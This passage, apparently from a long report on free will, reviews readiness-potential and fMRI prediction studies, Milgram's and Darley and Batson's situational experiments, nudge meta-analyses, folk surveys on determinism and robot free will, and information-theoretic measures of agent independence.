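The readiness potential shows that a movement is coming but reveals little about which of several actions a person will take. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that therefore gave people a choice between two buttons. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed the left or right button, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On about nine trials in ten, they reported deciding within a second of pressing.

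Soon and colleagues tested 36 people beforehand, scanned 14 who pressed a left and a right button about equally often without being told to, and analysed the scans of 12. A computer program learned from nine scanning sessions to distinguish the brain activity that went with left presses from the activity that went with right ones, then guessed the presses in a tenth session. A region at the very front of the brain contained information about the choice 7 seconds before the moment people reported making it. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which changes more slowly than the activity of neurons, so the team put the true lead at up to 10 seconds, which is too long to be explained by people misjudging when they decided.

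The program's predictions of the presses were early but weak. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts their accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing by coin toss.

Even this small advantage may not come from an early decision. People who try to choose at random switch between two options too often, on about 60 per cent of occasions. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, report that when two of them repeated the button task without a scanner, a program using only people's previous presses predicted the next one correctly 64.1 per cent of the time. The scanner might therefore have picked up a trace of the last press, such as a memory of it, rather than the beginning of the next choice.

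Soon and colleagues had tried to exclude this by arguing that the early signal appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial ended, and that the lengths of unbroken runs of left or right presses were consistent with random choice. Lages and colleagues reply that short runs in these data are more common than expected by chance. They recommend testing the predictions separately for trials after a left press and trials after a right press, so that knowing the last press gives no advantage.

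Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and 12 new volunteers, one of whom they excluded. They again found patterns at the front of the brain that preceded the choice and became more stable as it approached. But several of the same researchers took part, and they again selected people who naturally pressed both buttons about equally often, so the replication doesn't answer the objection about earlier presses.

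Even if Soon and colleagues are right about where the signal comes from, it is only a bias toward one button. Someone who knew that the driver took route A yesterday could also guess today's turn better than chance, and we don't usually think a habit of this strength takes away her freedom. In a press release on the German science news service idw, the team said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these regions have prepared.

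### Random drift toward a threshold

Libet's interpretation depends on the readiness potential being a sign of preparation. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed how it could arise without any. Their model treats the brain's tendency to move as a single quantity *x*, which changes a little at each small step in time:

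$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here *I* is a steady push toward moving, which comes from the person having agreed to move sooner or later. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls *x* back down more strongly the higher *x* is. The last term is noise, where *ξ* is a new random number at each step and *c* sets the size of the noise. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold.

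We can see how this works with some round numbers:

1. Let *I* be 0.1 and *k* be 0.5. The push and the leak then balance when *x* is 0.2.
2. Put the threshold at 0.3. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.2 and the person would never move.
3. Let *c* be 0.1. The noise now makes *x* wander, typically by about 0.1 above or below its resting level, so sooner or later it reaches 0.3.
4. A fluctuation takes about 2 seconds to fade, because the leak is slow. If *x* is at the threshold now, it was probably already fairly high a second ago.
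5. The experimenter lines up many recordings by the moment of movement and averages them. Each recording ends with *x* reaching the threshold, so the average shows a smooth climb toward it.

The climb is real, but it appears in the average because of how the experimenter selected the recordings. If we took a hundred shares whose prices move at random and lined up their charts at the moment each first hit a record high, the average chart would rise toward that moment, even though nobody planned the record highs.

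Schurger and colleagues ran Libet's task and chose the model's settings to reproduce how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely matched the average readiness potential of 14 people, from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before they moved. This is better evidence for the model than if they had chosen the settings to fit the brain recordings.

They also tested a new prediction. In a variant of the task, an unpredictable click sometimes told people to press the button immediately. If *x* is always drifting up and down, some clicks will come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. The recordings were consistent with this. Compared with trials in the slowest third of responses, trials in the fastest third showed a voltage drift in the direction of the readiness potential before the click sounded. This drift can't have been preparation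 for the click, because people couldn't predict when it would come.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only when its activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when people say they felt the urge to move. The start of the readiness potential is therefore not a decision that the person later becomes aware of. Schurger and colleagues compare the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, because the movement could still be stopped, just as someone quick enough could remove a domino further down.

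Random drift may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear on a screen and let them skip the wait whenever they liked. In other blocks, the experimenters told them when to skip. Before people skipped on their own initiative, their brain recordings became more alike across trials, which suggests a consistent process of preparation as well as noise. Schurger co-wrote both papers, so we should read this as an amendment to his model, not a rejection. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) concluded that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness of preparing to move.

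If Schurger's model is right, it removes most of the threat that Libet's experiment poses to free will, but it offers little support for free will itself. A movement that starts when noise crosses a threshold has no outside trigger, so it meets Frith's criterion for voluntary action, yet a random fluctuation is no more the person's own than a click from a loudspeaker. The model also doesn't show that the movement is uncaused. "Noise" here means activity unrelated to the task, and each fluctuation could have ordinary physical causes that determine it completely.

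### Giving away a thousand dollars

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so it is perhaps unsurprising that noise determined when they moved. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people have reasons for. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks of trials, people chose which of the two would receive $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key people pressed. The screen and keys were the same in both conditions, and the experimenters always asked people to respond as soon as they had decided.

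People took the donations seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on meaningful choices and 1 second on arbitrary ones. Their meaningful choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the arbitrary ones.

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary presses but not the meaningful ones. In the last second before arbitrary presses, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope in voltage (the direction of the readiness potential), but only 5 did before meaningful ones. People took longer over meaningful choices, which might have blurred the signal. Maoz and colleagues therefore compared each person's fastest meaningful choices with their slowest arbitrary ones, and the difference remained.

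The evidence that the signal is absent from meaningful choices is weaker than the evidence that it is smaller. The original analysis was inconclusive. After the researchers changed the baseline period, the data were about three times as likely if there was no signal as if there was one, which is only moderate support. Even if the signal is missing at one place on the scalp, the brain may still prepare these choices unconsciously elsewhere. Maoz and colleagues suggest something like this. They add a second process to Schurger's model, which compares how much a person values each option and settles the choice when the options matter. In their model, noise still fluctuates near the electrode during meaningful choices but doesn't determine them.

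This result considerably weakens the usual argument from Libet. If the readiness potential were the brain's general way of deciding before we are aware of deciding, it should also precede choices about $1,000. We blame and praise people mainly for choices they had reasons for, and the signal shrinks or disappears before such choices.

The donors in Maoz's experiment had a goal, but two names on a screen prompted each choice. Libet's students had no prompt, but their only goal was to do what the experimenter wanted. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) describes four features that help make an act voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, no immediate outside trigger starts it, and it is goal-directed or responsive to reasons. Most brain studies concentrate on only one of these. When the driver leaves her usual road for the coast, unprompted and because she wants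 to see the sea, her action has all four. Khalighinejad's volunteers came a little closer to this, because they could skip a wait when they liked, but avoiding a few dull seconds is a minor goal.

### Orders from a man in a grey coat

*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* treats situations that influence us without our noticing as a separate threat to free will from Libet's experiments. The worry is that people have goals and reasons, but some minor feature of the situation determines whether they act on them.

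The best-known evidence comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), for which the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, telling them it was a study of memory. Each man was told to shock another person, the "learner", for every wrong answer and raise the voltage each time, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor in the next room and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using four increasingly firm phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts.

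Milgram then changed the situation, with new participants each time, and reported the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Situation | Participants | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 40% |
| Participant has to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 40 | about 20% |
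| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 40 | 10% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 20 | 0% |

We can use these averages to estimate roughly how many individuals would act differently in different situations. Suppose the men in each condition were alike, so that 65 in every 100 would obey when alone with the experimenter and 10 would obey after two colleagues had refused. Then at least 55 would behave differently in the two situations. The number could reach 75 only if the 10 who obeyed despite the rebels would all have refused on their own, which is hard to believe. So for more than half of these men, whether they went on giving shocks depended on who else was in the room. We can't tell from the figures which men those were, because someone who obeyed alone might have obeyed in either situation.

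If anything, these results suggest that the obedient men could have refused, since most of them, with the same character and values, would apparently have done so in another version of the experiment. They would probably also pass Fischer and Ravizza's test of reactivity. But they were not very *resistant*, since most of them seemed not to want to hurt the learner yet obeyed, many while protesting or sweating.

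It also matters whether a change in the situation gave people a better reason to stop. Two colleagues who refuse show a participant that refusing is possible and that others think the shocks are wrong. When the experimenter left the room and telephoned his orders, obedience fell by about two thirds, even though this changed nothing about what the shocks did to the learner. Some participants then secretly gave weaker shocks than ordered and assured the experimenter that they were following instructions. They wanted to spare the learner but apparently found it hard to defy him in person.

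Milgram's participants could not have pleaded duress, because nobody threatened them. But their behaviour raises a difficulty for the defence's standard of "reasonable firmness", since 26 of 40 ordinary men did not resist a stranger who had no power to punish them.

Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment, so Jerry Burger, in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped each session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to leave. At that point 28 of 40 people were ready to go further, compared with 33 of 40 in a similar condition of Milgram's. Doliński and colleagues used the same stopping point in Poland for *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), and 72 of 80 people reached it. When Burger had an actor refuse to continue, 63 per cent of the participants still went on, so seeing one person refuse seems to help people resist much less than seeing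 two refuse did in Milgram's experiment.

A more serious doubt is whether the participants believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analysed what Milgram's participants said afterwards. Those who believed that the learner was really in pain were less likely to obey. Some of the 26 who obeyed may therefore have guessed that the shocks were fake, and the true proportion of people willing to hurt someone on command may be lower than 65 per cent. This weakens the baseline more than the comparisons between conditions, unless some conditions were more convincing than others. Pressing the learner's hand onto a plate may well have been more convincing than hearing a knock on a wall.

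### Seminarians in a hurry

Milgram's experimenter told people what to do. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson varied how hurried people were, which seems trivial by comparison. They asked 40 students at a theological seminary in Princeton to walk to another building and give a short talk. About half were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and the rest about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger whom two religious men have passed by. The experimenters told some students that they were already late, some to go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

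Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of those who had to go straight over and 10 per cent of those who were late. The topic of the talk made less difference. Fifty-three per cent of those thinking about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but Darley and Batson did not find this difference statistically significant.

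If the groups were alike, about half of the students would have helped in one condition and not in the other. But this estimate is very rough, because the 10 per cent was one student out of ten and the 63 per cent was five out of eight. The small sample also weakens the result about the parable. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the data fitted an effect of the parable at least as well as no effect. People often retell the study as proof that thinking about kindness doesn't make anyone kinder, which goes well beyond the evidence.

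Being late was also relevant, because somebody was waiting for the student. Batson and colleagues examined this in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978), with another 40 students. Those in a hurry again helped less, but mainly when they believed the experimenter really needed them to arrive on time. This suggests that at least some of the seminarians were torn between two obligations and gave too much weight to the one they had already accepted. If so, they still acted for a reason, though not a very good one, since the man might have been seriously ill.

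A student who hurried past because he never took in what he saw could not weigh the man's need as a reason to stop. Hurry may in this way reduce a person's control without forcing or deceiving him. We can't tell from the helping rates alone whether a student was in this position or noticed the man, felt bad and kept walking.

### Nudges

Experiments that pressure people to obey or hurry involve small groups, but governments and companies use milder influences, such as nudges, on millions of people. A nudge makes one option easier to choose without removing the others or making them much more expensive. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. If small features of a situation largely determine what people do, nudges should have large effects.

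In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. At this size, the average person who gets the nudge does more of the desired thing than about two thirds of those who don't. Bakdash and Marusich criticise the figure in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (2022).

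That average depends on which studies journals publish. If they mostly publish studies in which nudges worked, nudges will look effective even if many failed in unpublished studies. Mertens and colleagues found signs of moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used a set of statistical models to correct for this bias and found no remaining evidence of an overall effect. Bakdash and Marusich found that small and negative effects were conspicuously missing from the data, which they also attributed to publication bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, reached a similar conclusion from the same data.

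Maier's corrected average is close to zero, but it can include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing. We can avoid much of the publication problem by looking at trials whose results are available whether or not they succeeded. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, covers all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which design and test nudges for government. The trials included about 23 million people in total. The nudges increased the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

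An effect of 1.4 percentage points implies that at least 14 people in every 1,000 acted differently because of the nudge. The number may be higher if the nudge annoyed some people into doing the opposite. The effect is far smaller than Milgram's, which suggests that the design of a form or a letter doesn't usually decide what people do.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether someone tells them about the nudge. A person who wants to save for retirement but never gets round to the paperwork may be better able to pursue her own goal when her employer enrols her. A nudge that works mainly on willing people, even after they know about it, has little in common with the brainwashing of Beth, the philosopher in Mele's example.

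### How it feels to follow an order

Many people who do harm on command say they were only following orders. They might say this just to avoid blame, or orders might change how acting feels. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues tried to find out without asking directly. They tested several dozen women in pairs. One woman could earn a small sum by pressing a key that gave the other a painful but safe shock or, in some groups, took a little of her money. A second key did no harm. The women took turns in the two roles. In some trials, the woman at the keys chose freely which to press, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her which to press.

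Each keypress produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the woman estimated the delay. People usually judge such a delay to be shorter after a voluntary movement than after an involuntary one. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling that one has caused an act and its consequences. The women gave longer estimates when they had acted on orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

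*Only giving orders*, from the same group, reports the effect again. People who received orders judged the delay to be longer than people who chose freely did, whether or not the key delivered a shock. The experiment also had "commanders", who used a keyboard to tell somebody else what to do. Their estimates did not differ between trials in which they gave orders and trials in which the other person chose, so the feeling of agency that the person following the order loses does not seem to pass to the person giving it. This might help to explain how a group can do something that none of its members feels responsible for, though misjudging a delay by a few hundred milliseconds is weak evidence for that explanation.

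Caspar's team calls the ordered trials "coercive", but nobody threatened the women. In this report's terms, an authority prompted their choices but did not coerce them, so the experiment does not measure the effect of being threatened with a gun. It also does not measure whether the women could have refused. The difference is a group average, so it can't show how much any particular woman felt like the author of her act.

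A weaker sense of agency is different from weaker control. The women pressed the key they meant to press and knew what it would do. Similarly, other experimenters have tried to change people's belief in free will, which is different from changing whether they have it. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later paper from the group, mentions a worker who neglects something important because his manager tells him to. He may sincerely feel that the result is not quite his doing, and a court could accept that he feels this way without concluding that he was unable to refuse.

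## Surveys of what people count as free will, in humans and machines

Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate often claim that ordinary people agree with them. Robert Kane writes that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" who see a conflict between freedom and determinism until clever philosophers talk them out of it. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, argue that incompatibilists need this support more, because their kind of freedom requires more to be true of the world. If people don't assume that choices are uncaused when they praise and blame each other, it is hard to see why a theory of free will should include that assumption.

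### Jeremy, Jill and the twins

Nahmias and colleagues tested Kane's claim on students at Florida State University who had never taken a college philosophy course. They described deterministic worlds without using the word "determinism", because in trial surveys some students took it to mean "the lack of free will" and many others thought it meant being resolute.

In one story, a supercomputer uses all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world to deduce, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195. He does. Most students thought this scenario impossible, so the researchers told them to imagine it anyway and asked whether Jeremy robs the bank "of his own free will". Other groups read that Jeremy saves a child or goes jogging.

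A second story describes a universe that starts again and again from the same conditions, and every time a woman called Jill decides to steal a necklace. In the third, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Fred and Barney are identical twins, but Fred grows up in a selfish family and Barney in a kind one. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps the money, and Barney returns the wallet he found to its owner.

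| Story | "Of his/her own free will" | Morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

Some of these groups were small. The 76 per cent for the bank robbery is 16 out of 21 students, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 55 to 89 per cent. But every group leaned the same way, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

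The team's fuller report, *Surveying Freedom* (2005), adds a question about alternatives. Two thirds of one group said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank. But when he saved the child, 62 per cent said that he could not have chosen otherwise. Most students in another group had said that he saved the child of his own free will. This looks like Frankfurt's verdict on Jones, who is responsible without having an alternative. Different students answered the two questions, though, so we can't be sure that any one student held both opinions.

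The researchers also ran pilot studies about a man whose brain someone else had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Almost everyone said that he was neither free nor responsible. These students apparently thought that manipulation ruled out a free choice but prior causes did not, so they did not already think of determinism as a kind of manipulation. That doesn't refute Pereboom, who argues that they should think of it that way once they fail to find a relevant difference between his four cases.

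### Universe A

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got very different answers by asking a more general question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, whatever happened before completely causes everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, that decision "had to happen". Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe is more like B.

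The researchers then asked some students whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions. Eighty-six per cent said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Seventy-two per cent said that Bill was fully morally responsible. With a shorter version of the story, 50 per cent did.

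Nichols and Knobe suspect that emotion explains the difference. They think most people hold an incompatibilist theory, but a horrible crime upsets them so much that they blame the criminal anyway. Bill's story also names a person and the abstract question doesn't, so they ran another experiment in which every question was about a particular man. Most students said that a tax cheat in Universe A could not be fully responsible, but a clear majority said that a rapist there could be. In Universe B, most thought that either man could be.

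This is good evidence that emotion influences people's answers, but emotion can't explain all of them. Nobody is angry with Jeremy for going jogging, yet 79 per cent said he did it of his own free will. Nichols and Knobe give less weight to answers about free will because "free will" has become a philosophers' term. They asked only about responsibility, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The word "fully" may matter too, since someone could think determinism reduces Bill's responsibility without removing it.

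The phrase "had to happen" may also be a problem. Nahmias and colleagues warn that people may reject freedom in a deterministic world if the description makes that world sound ruled by fate. However, the students who judged Bill had read the same description as those who answered the abstract question, so the wording alone can't explain why the two groups disagreed.

Nichols and Knobe also told 19 people about the contradiction and asked them to resolve it. Ten decided that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine decided that Bill is.

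### Whether thoughts still make a difference

Nahmias and Dylan Murray offer another explanation of the abstract answers, which philosophers call "bypassing". Suppose a student hears that earlier events cause everything and concludes that the driver will take the coast road whatever she believes or wants. He then denies that she is free, but he has misunderstood determinism. If determinism is true, her wishes have causes, but they can still affect what she does. The two drivers who learned from their trips followed a deterministic rule, and they turned different ways because they valued the routes differently.

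Many people seem to make this mistake. When asked whether people's actions in a deterministic universe depend on their beliefs and values, participants say no. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, notes that many later studies have found the same. Most researchers in the field treat the answer as a misunderstanding that better questions would prevent, but Knobe thinks it shows what people really believe about human action.

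Knobe's best evidence is a comparison with computers. People say that a computer's output in a deterministic universe would still depend on its data and code, so they can evidently follow a chain of causes when no human is involved. They also think that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream, but not that she could resist it. Knobe concludes that people see determinism as a threat to ordinary self-control as well as to responsibility.

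Sam Murray (a different Murray) replied below Knobe's post. He, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had found that a fair number of participants agreed both that a person would do something "no matter what" and that there was at least a slight chance the person could have chosen not to, even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. Murray infers that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe answers that these people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but don't spend decades worrying about them. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* lists about as many studies that seem to show people are natural incompatibilists as studies that seem to show the opposite.

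Contradictory answers are consistent with both Knobe's and Murray's explanations, so they don't show which is right. Whichever is right, the 86 per cent figure is little support for incompatibilism, because compatibilists also deny that people would be free if their beliefs and wishes made no difference to what they did. A student who rejects freedom for that reason, even sincerely, has not rejected compatibilism.

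### Beliefs about the mind, and professional philosophers

*Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism* (Carstensen, Sellmaier and colleagues, 2025) compared dualists, who think the mind is something more than matter, with physicalists, who think everything is physical. Their agreement suggests that belief in a soul outside the physical world is not what makes determinism seem threatening. It doesn't rule out bypassing, because both groups could misunderstand determinism in the same way. List cites the paper to support his view that the common-sense picture of a free choice is a "fork in the road".

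The systematic review *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* covers 36 studies with 10,176 participants from countries including the United States, Singapore, India, Turkey and Germany. Most participants, especially educated Americans, understood free will mainly as the ability to choose according to one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. Courts take a similar view. The evidence about determinism, dualism and consciousness was inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether people also think a free choice must be uncaused.

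*Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, who at least know what determinism means. Most respondents accepted or leaned toward compatibilism. Libertarianism was a distant second, ahead of the view that there is no free will. A non-specialist may reasonably give some weight to which view is popular among people who have studied the arguments, but its popularity doesn't strengthen the arguments themselves, such as Lewis's reply to van Inwagen.

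### Robots with feelings

The most direct study of machines is *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall, a chapter in a volume edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. It concerns imaginary future robots that look, talk and act just like humans but have metal and plastic bodies and sophisticated computers instead of brains. According to *Feeling free* (2019), a post about the research on the blog Conscious Entities, people were more inclined to credit robots with free will when told that the robots were conscious, and conscious emotional experience mattered most.

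This result is surprising if free will is mainly about planning and self-control, since a robot could presumably do both without feeling anything. People may connect feelings with having something at stake. A route planner has nothing at stake in whether anyone reaches the address, so its goal hardly seems to be its own. A robot that could be disappointed might seem to have a goal in a fuller sense. If so, people's answers about feeling may reflect whether they think the robot's goals are its own.

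List doesn't require consciousness for free will, so on his account the public could deny free will to a machine that has it. He mentions Astobiza (2024), *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, and says that the beliefs it describes point to a "broadly negative" answer. We should be careful about comparing this with the robot stories, where the researcher can state that a robot has feelings. People who judge a real machine have to guess, and someone who denies it free will may think that it feels nothing, that its programmers control it, or that no machine could be free. These opinions have different implications for future machines, but a single yes-or-no question can't separate them.

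Surveys of this kind are good evidence of how people use the concept of free will. They can show that a philosopher who claims to speak for common sense is wrong about what people think, and they may help predict who the public will blame when a machine causes harm. They can't show whether a machine or a person actually has free will, because people's opinions about the route planner, for example, don't change how much control it has over its route.

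### Whether doubters start to cheat

Surveys and experiments also examine what happens when people lose their belief in free will. Krausová and Hazan write that "it has been proven" that people give up responsibilities and start to cheat when they hear deterministic arguments. They use this to argue that the sense of free will is important in human thinking, and that designers of human-like machines should therefore take an interest in it.

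The usual source for the claim is a 2008 paper by the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler. Students who read a passage presenting free will as an illusion cheated more on an arithmetic test than students who read a neutral passage. The finding became famous but has not held up well. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) recount that the Open Science Collaboration failed to reproduce it in 2015, in a project that repeated 100 prominent psychology experiments. Other researchers also had trouble finding effects on behaviour, and Vohs and Schooler were among those who reported this in 2014.

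A 2023 meta-analysis by Genschow and colleagues combined many such experiments, published and unpublished. It found that texts attacking free will do weaken people's belief in it, but after correcting for small samples and publication bias, it found no good evidence that this changes how people behave. Krausová and Hazan wrote before these failures became known, but the claim is not proven.

Greene and Cohen predict that people will want less retribution as they learn more about the brain. Consistent with this, Monroe and colleagues describe studies in which weakening belief in free will made people attribute less responsibility to offenders and favour milder punishments for serious wrongs. But these studies used the same kind of manipulation as the cheating experiment, so the same caution applies.

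Any effect that does appear is also hard to interpret. A text that calls free will an illusion may persuade readers that their efforts make no difference, which is the bypassing mistake again. If those readers cheated more, we would learn something about the effects of fatalism, but not about how people behave when they understand and accept determinism.

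## Mathematical and computational models of independence

Instead of asking people how independent a machine or a person is, perhaps we can measure it directly. Information theory expresses uncertainty in bits, where one bit is our uncertainty about a fair coin before we look at it. The *mutual information* between two things is how much learning about one reduces our uncertainty about the other. A coin and an accurate photograph of it share one bit, and two separately tossed coins share none. In symbols,

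$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is our uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X\mid Y)$ is what remains of it once we know $Y$.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use mutual information to look for individuals, such as cells, organisms and ant colonies, in data about how things change over time. They divide the world into a system $S$ and its environment $E$, and ask where the information about the system's next state, $S'$, comes from. Three of their quantities bear on independence:

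- $A^* = I(S';S)$ is self-determination, or how much the system's present state tells us about its next one.
- $A = I(S';S\mid E)$ is self-determination given the environment, or how much the system's present state tells us if we already know the state of the environment.
- $nC = I(S';E\mid S)$ is dependence on the environment, or how much the environment tells us if we already know the state of the system.

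### Three small systems

Suppose a system and its environment can each be on or off, and two independent fair coin flips set their present states. A copier's next state is the environment's present state. An unchanging system keeps its present state. An "exclusive-or" system's next state is on if the two present states differ, and off if they match.

| System | Next state | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
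| Copier | $S' = E$ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Unchanging | $S' = S$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | on if $S$ and $E$ differ | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

We can predict the copier's next state perfectly from the environment, but no better than chance from its own current state. For the exclusive-or system, knowing only its current state or only the environment leaves the next state a fifty-fifty guess, though the two together determine it. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of its behaviour comes from the system itself. Similarly, a driver's turn may depend on both where she wants to go and which road is closed.

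The unchanging system gets the most independent score in every column. This assumes many copies of the system, half of them on and half off. A single copy would have no uncertainty to explain and would score zero in every column. A switch that has rusted in position behaves like this. Its surroundings don't affect it, but it can't pursue a goal because it represents no outcome and never adjusts what it does, so independence alone can't be free will.

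As Krakauer and colleagues point out, a dependence score of zero requires only that the environment's effects on the system be predictable from the system's own state, not that there be no effects. For example, a driver who knew the exact timing of every traffic light could score zero and still stop at each red one.

Observation alone can't always distinguish a system that copies its environment from one that ignores it. If the system and its environment always happen to be in the same state, $A^*$ is 1 bit and the other two quantities are 0 in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to change the environment and see whether the system follows. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) use a different measure, integrated information, which they calculate from interventions of this kind on the system's parts rather than from observed correlations. It measures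 how far a system constrains itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts do.

One simulated creature, with two sensors, three internal units and two motors, catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others with 97.7 per cent accuracy. Its integrated information is higher when it is described as these seven units than as the 72 logic gates inside them, which fits List's view that agency belongs to a higher level of description than physics.

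Another difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Krakauer and colleagues show that $A^*$ and $A$ never fall as we include more in the system. The driver together with her car is at least as self-determined as the driver alone, and adding the rest of the county can't make the system less so. They suggest expanding the boundary until adding more no longer improves our predictions. We also have to choose a time scale, since the patterns may disappear over very short or very long intervals.

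Of the five meanings of "independent", high self-determination is closest to *resistant*, and low dependence is closest to *unprompted*. None of these quantities detects manipulation. Once the neuroscientist's implant has given the driver a strong wish to see the sea, that wish is part of her present state and predicts her route as well as any other wish would.

Goals are harder to define in this kind of mathematics than boundaries. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) accepts the common view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He formally defines entities, actions and perceptions, but not the pursuit of goals. He counts something as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable, which he says is also true of a soap bubble.

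### Computing the options and picking one

Other models start with choice. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) presents a two-stage model in which an agent first computes its options and then takes the one it prefers. In the paper's example, "greedy John" can choose between an action that leaves him with $2 million and one that leaves him with $1 million. He prefers situations in which he is richer, so he takes the $2 million. The outcome is determined, but John reaches it by using a description of the world in which both actions are possible.

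On this account, a chess program has free will, but blinking does not involve it. McCarthy thinks almost all animal behaviour also happens without free will, because a frog that sees a fly, for example, probably reacts without comparing consequences. Much human behaviour does too, since people often practise to replace comparison with an automatic response.

McCarthy proposed testing apes with a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape practised on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, one could reasonably conclude that the ape was predicting where the prize would go.

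Behaviour alone can't always show whether a program has free will. One program for noughts and crosses might choose its moves by looking ahead, and another by finding each position in a table that lists the right move. Both make the same moves, but by McCarthy's definition only the first has free will. This distinction seems sensible if free will is a way of deciding.

An agent can be goal-directed in McCarthy's model without being very independent. A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position resembles the copier, if we treat the board as its environment. The model also takes the agent's preferences as given, so John would have just as much simple deterministic free will if someone had implanted his greed the night before. McCarthy accepts that praise and blame require more structure.

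### What a machine can do but won't

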